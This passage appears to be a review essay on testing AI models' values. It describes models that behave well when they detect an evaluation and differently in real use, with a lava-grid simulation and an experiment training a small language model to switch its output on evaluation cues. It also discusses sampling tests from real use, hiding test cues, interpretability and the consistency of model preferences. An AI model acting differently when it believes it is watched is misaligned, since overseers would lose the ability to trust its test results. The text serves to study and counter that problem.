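A simulation shows how the problem could arise. A program has to cross a grid without falling into lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One version of the program always avoids lava. Another avoids it only when it detects many guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky short cut. In the tests, the two versions failed about equally rarely, the first 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In real use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

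Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to print one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a different label when they announced ordinary use. The model did this perfectly on new prompts, but when the announcements were reworded, it printed the right label only 16% of the time and usually printed no valid label at all. The experiment shows that a model can learn to change its behaviour in response to a cue. Santos-Grueiro also suggests that a built-in bias towards simple behaviour won't rule out such switching in practice. That doesn't follow, because the training examples taught the switch directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce one.

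Developers can draw their test cases at random from real use instead of writing them. If a model behaves well in every one of 1,000 such cases, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of cases like those, provided it can't tell that it is being tested. This is little evidence of how it will behave in situations that are very rare or that haven't arisen yet.

Researchers can also remove the cues that reveal a test. Santos-Grueiro proves that the less a model can tell about whether it is in a test, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and use. If its best guess is right 55% of the time, for example, the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points. This limit is useful, but a 10-point difference still leaves room for a disaster. Wang and colleagues suggest using choices with no obviously right answer. A model that recognises such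 a test has little to gain from faking a preference for, say, metaphors.

The remaining option is to examine the model's internal activity, which researchers can record in far more detail than a person's. Two models that behave identically in a test may compute their answers differently. Researchers could look for activity that tracks whether the input is a test, suppress it, and see whether the model's choices change. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that present methods are good enough for guarantees. Researchers also have to know what the parts they are looking at mean, as with Armstrong's poker player.

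### Is "value" the right word?

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines a language model's values as a hidden, stable structure of preferences that shows in its judgements across many contexts. Freedman and Toni draw on a similar view of belief, in which having a belief depends on stable patterns in what one says and does and not on what one is made of. On this approach, if a model protects patients from missed diagnoses in many kinds of cases, it values their safety in the sense that matters for predicting its behaviour. Wang and colleagues use "preference" in this descriptive way and take no position on whether models have experiences.

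Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the patterns are stable enough. They note that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, so they test whether the choices extend sensibly to new cases. For example, if a model picks "a charity vaccinates 200 children" over "a town gets a new library" half the time, it should pick the charity at least as often when the charity vaccinates 300. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives.

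On average, only 59.5% of the resulting series never went down as the outcome improved. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so they understood which was better. The test is strict, since one dip from 50% to 48% fails a whole series, and most series did rise overall. But failures were much more common for outcomes about religion and personal freedom than for outcomes about saving lives, whereas random slips would be spread evenly.

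Models often did better when they could reason before answering, but larger models didn't reliably do better than smaller ones. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 passed 59% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini passed 74%. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent preferences, but they counted circular preferences among fixed options, which is an easier test to pass.

Sceptics have two further arguments. Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe a language model as able to play an enormous number of characters. If so, a test may reveal the values of whichever character the prompt called up. Also, Maria's unease helped to show that she valued her promise, but a model's apology is weaker evidence of its values because the model can produce one as easily as any other text.

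Defenders can reply that people are inconsistent too, and that nobody denies a person has values because she behaves differently at work and at home. How consistent a pattern must be across situations to count as a value is partly a matter of definition. A report of a value should at least list the situations in which somebody has checked it. A hospital, for example, would learn more from "ranks privacy low in four harnesses" than from "doesn't value privacy".

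The disagreement is sharper when a model is given instructions. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a file of instructions that ranked five moral values in an order very unlike its usual one, and in one harness its work then followed the new order exactly. A sceptic will say that such instructions don't change anyone's values. A nurse, for example, may follow a hospital policy she dislikes without changing her values, and we would learn more about them from the policies she refused to follow. Similarly, researchers could give a model steadily worse instructions and record when it refuses to follow them.
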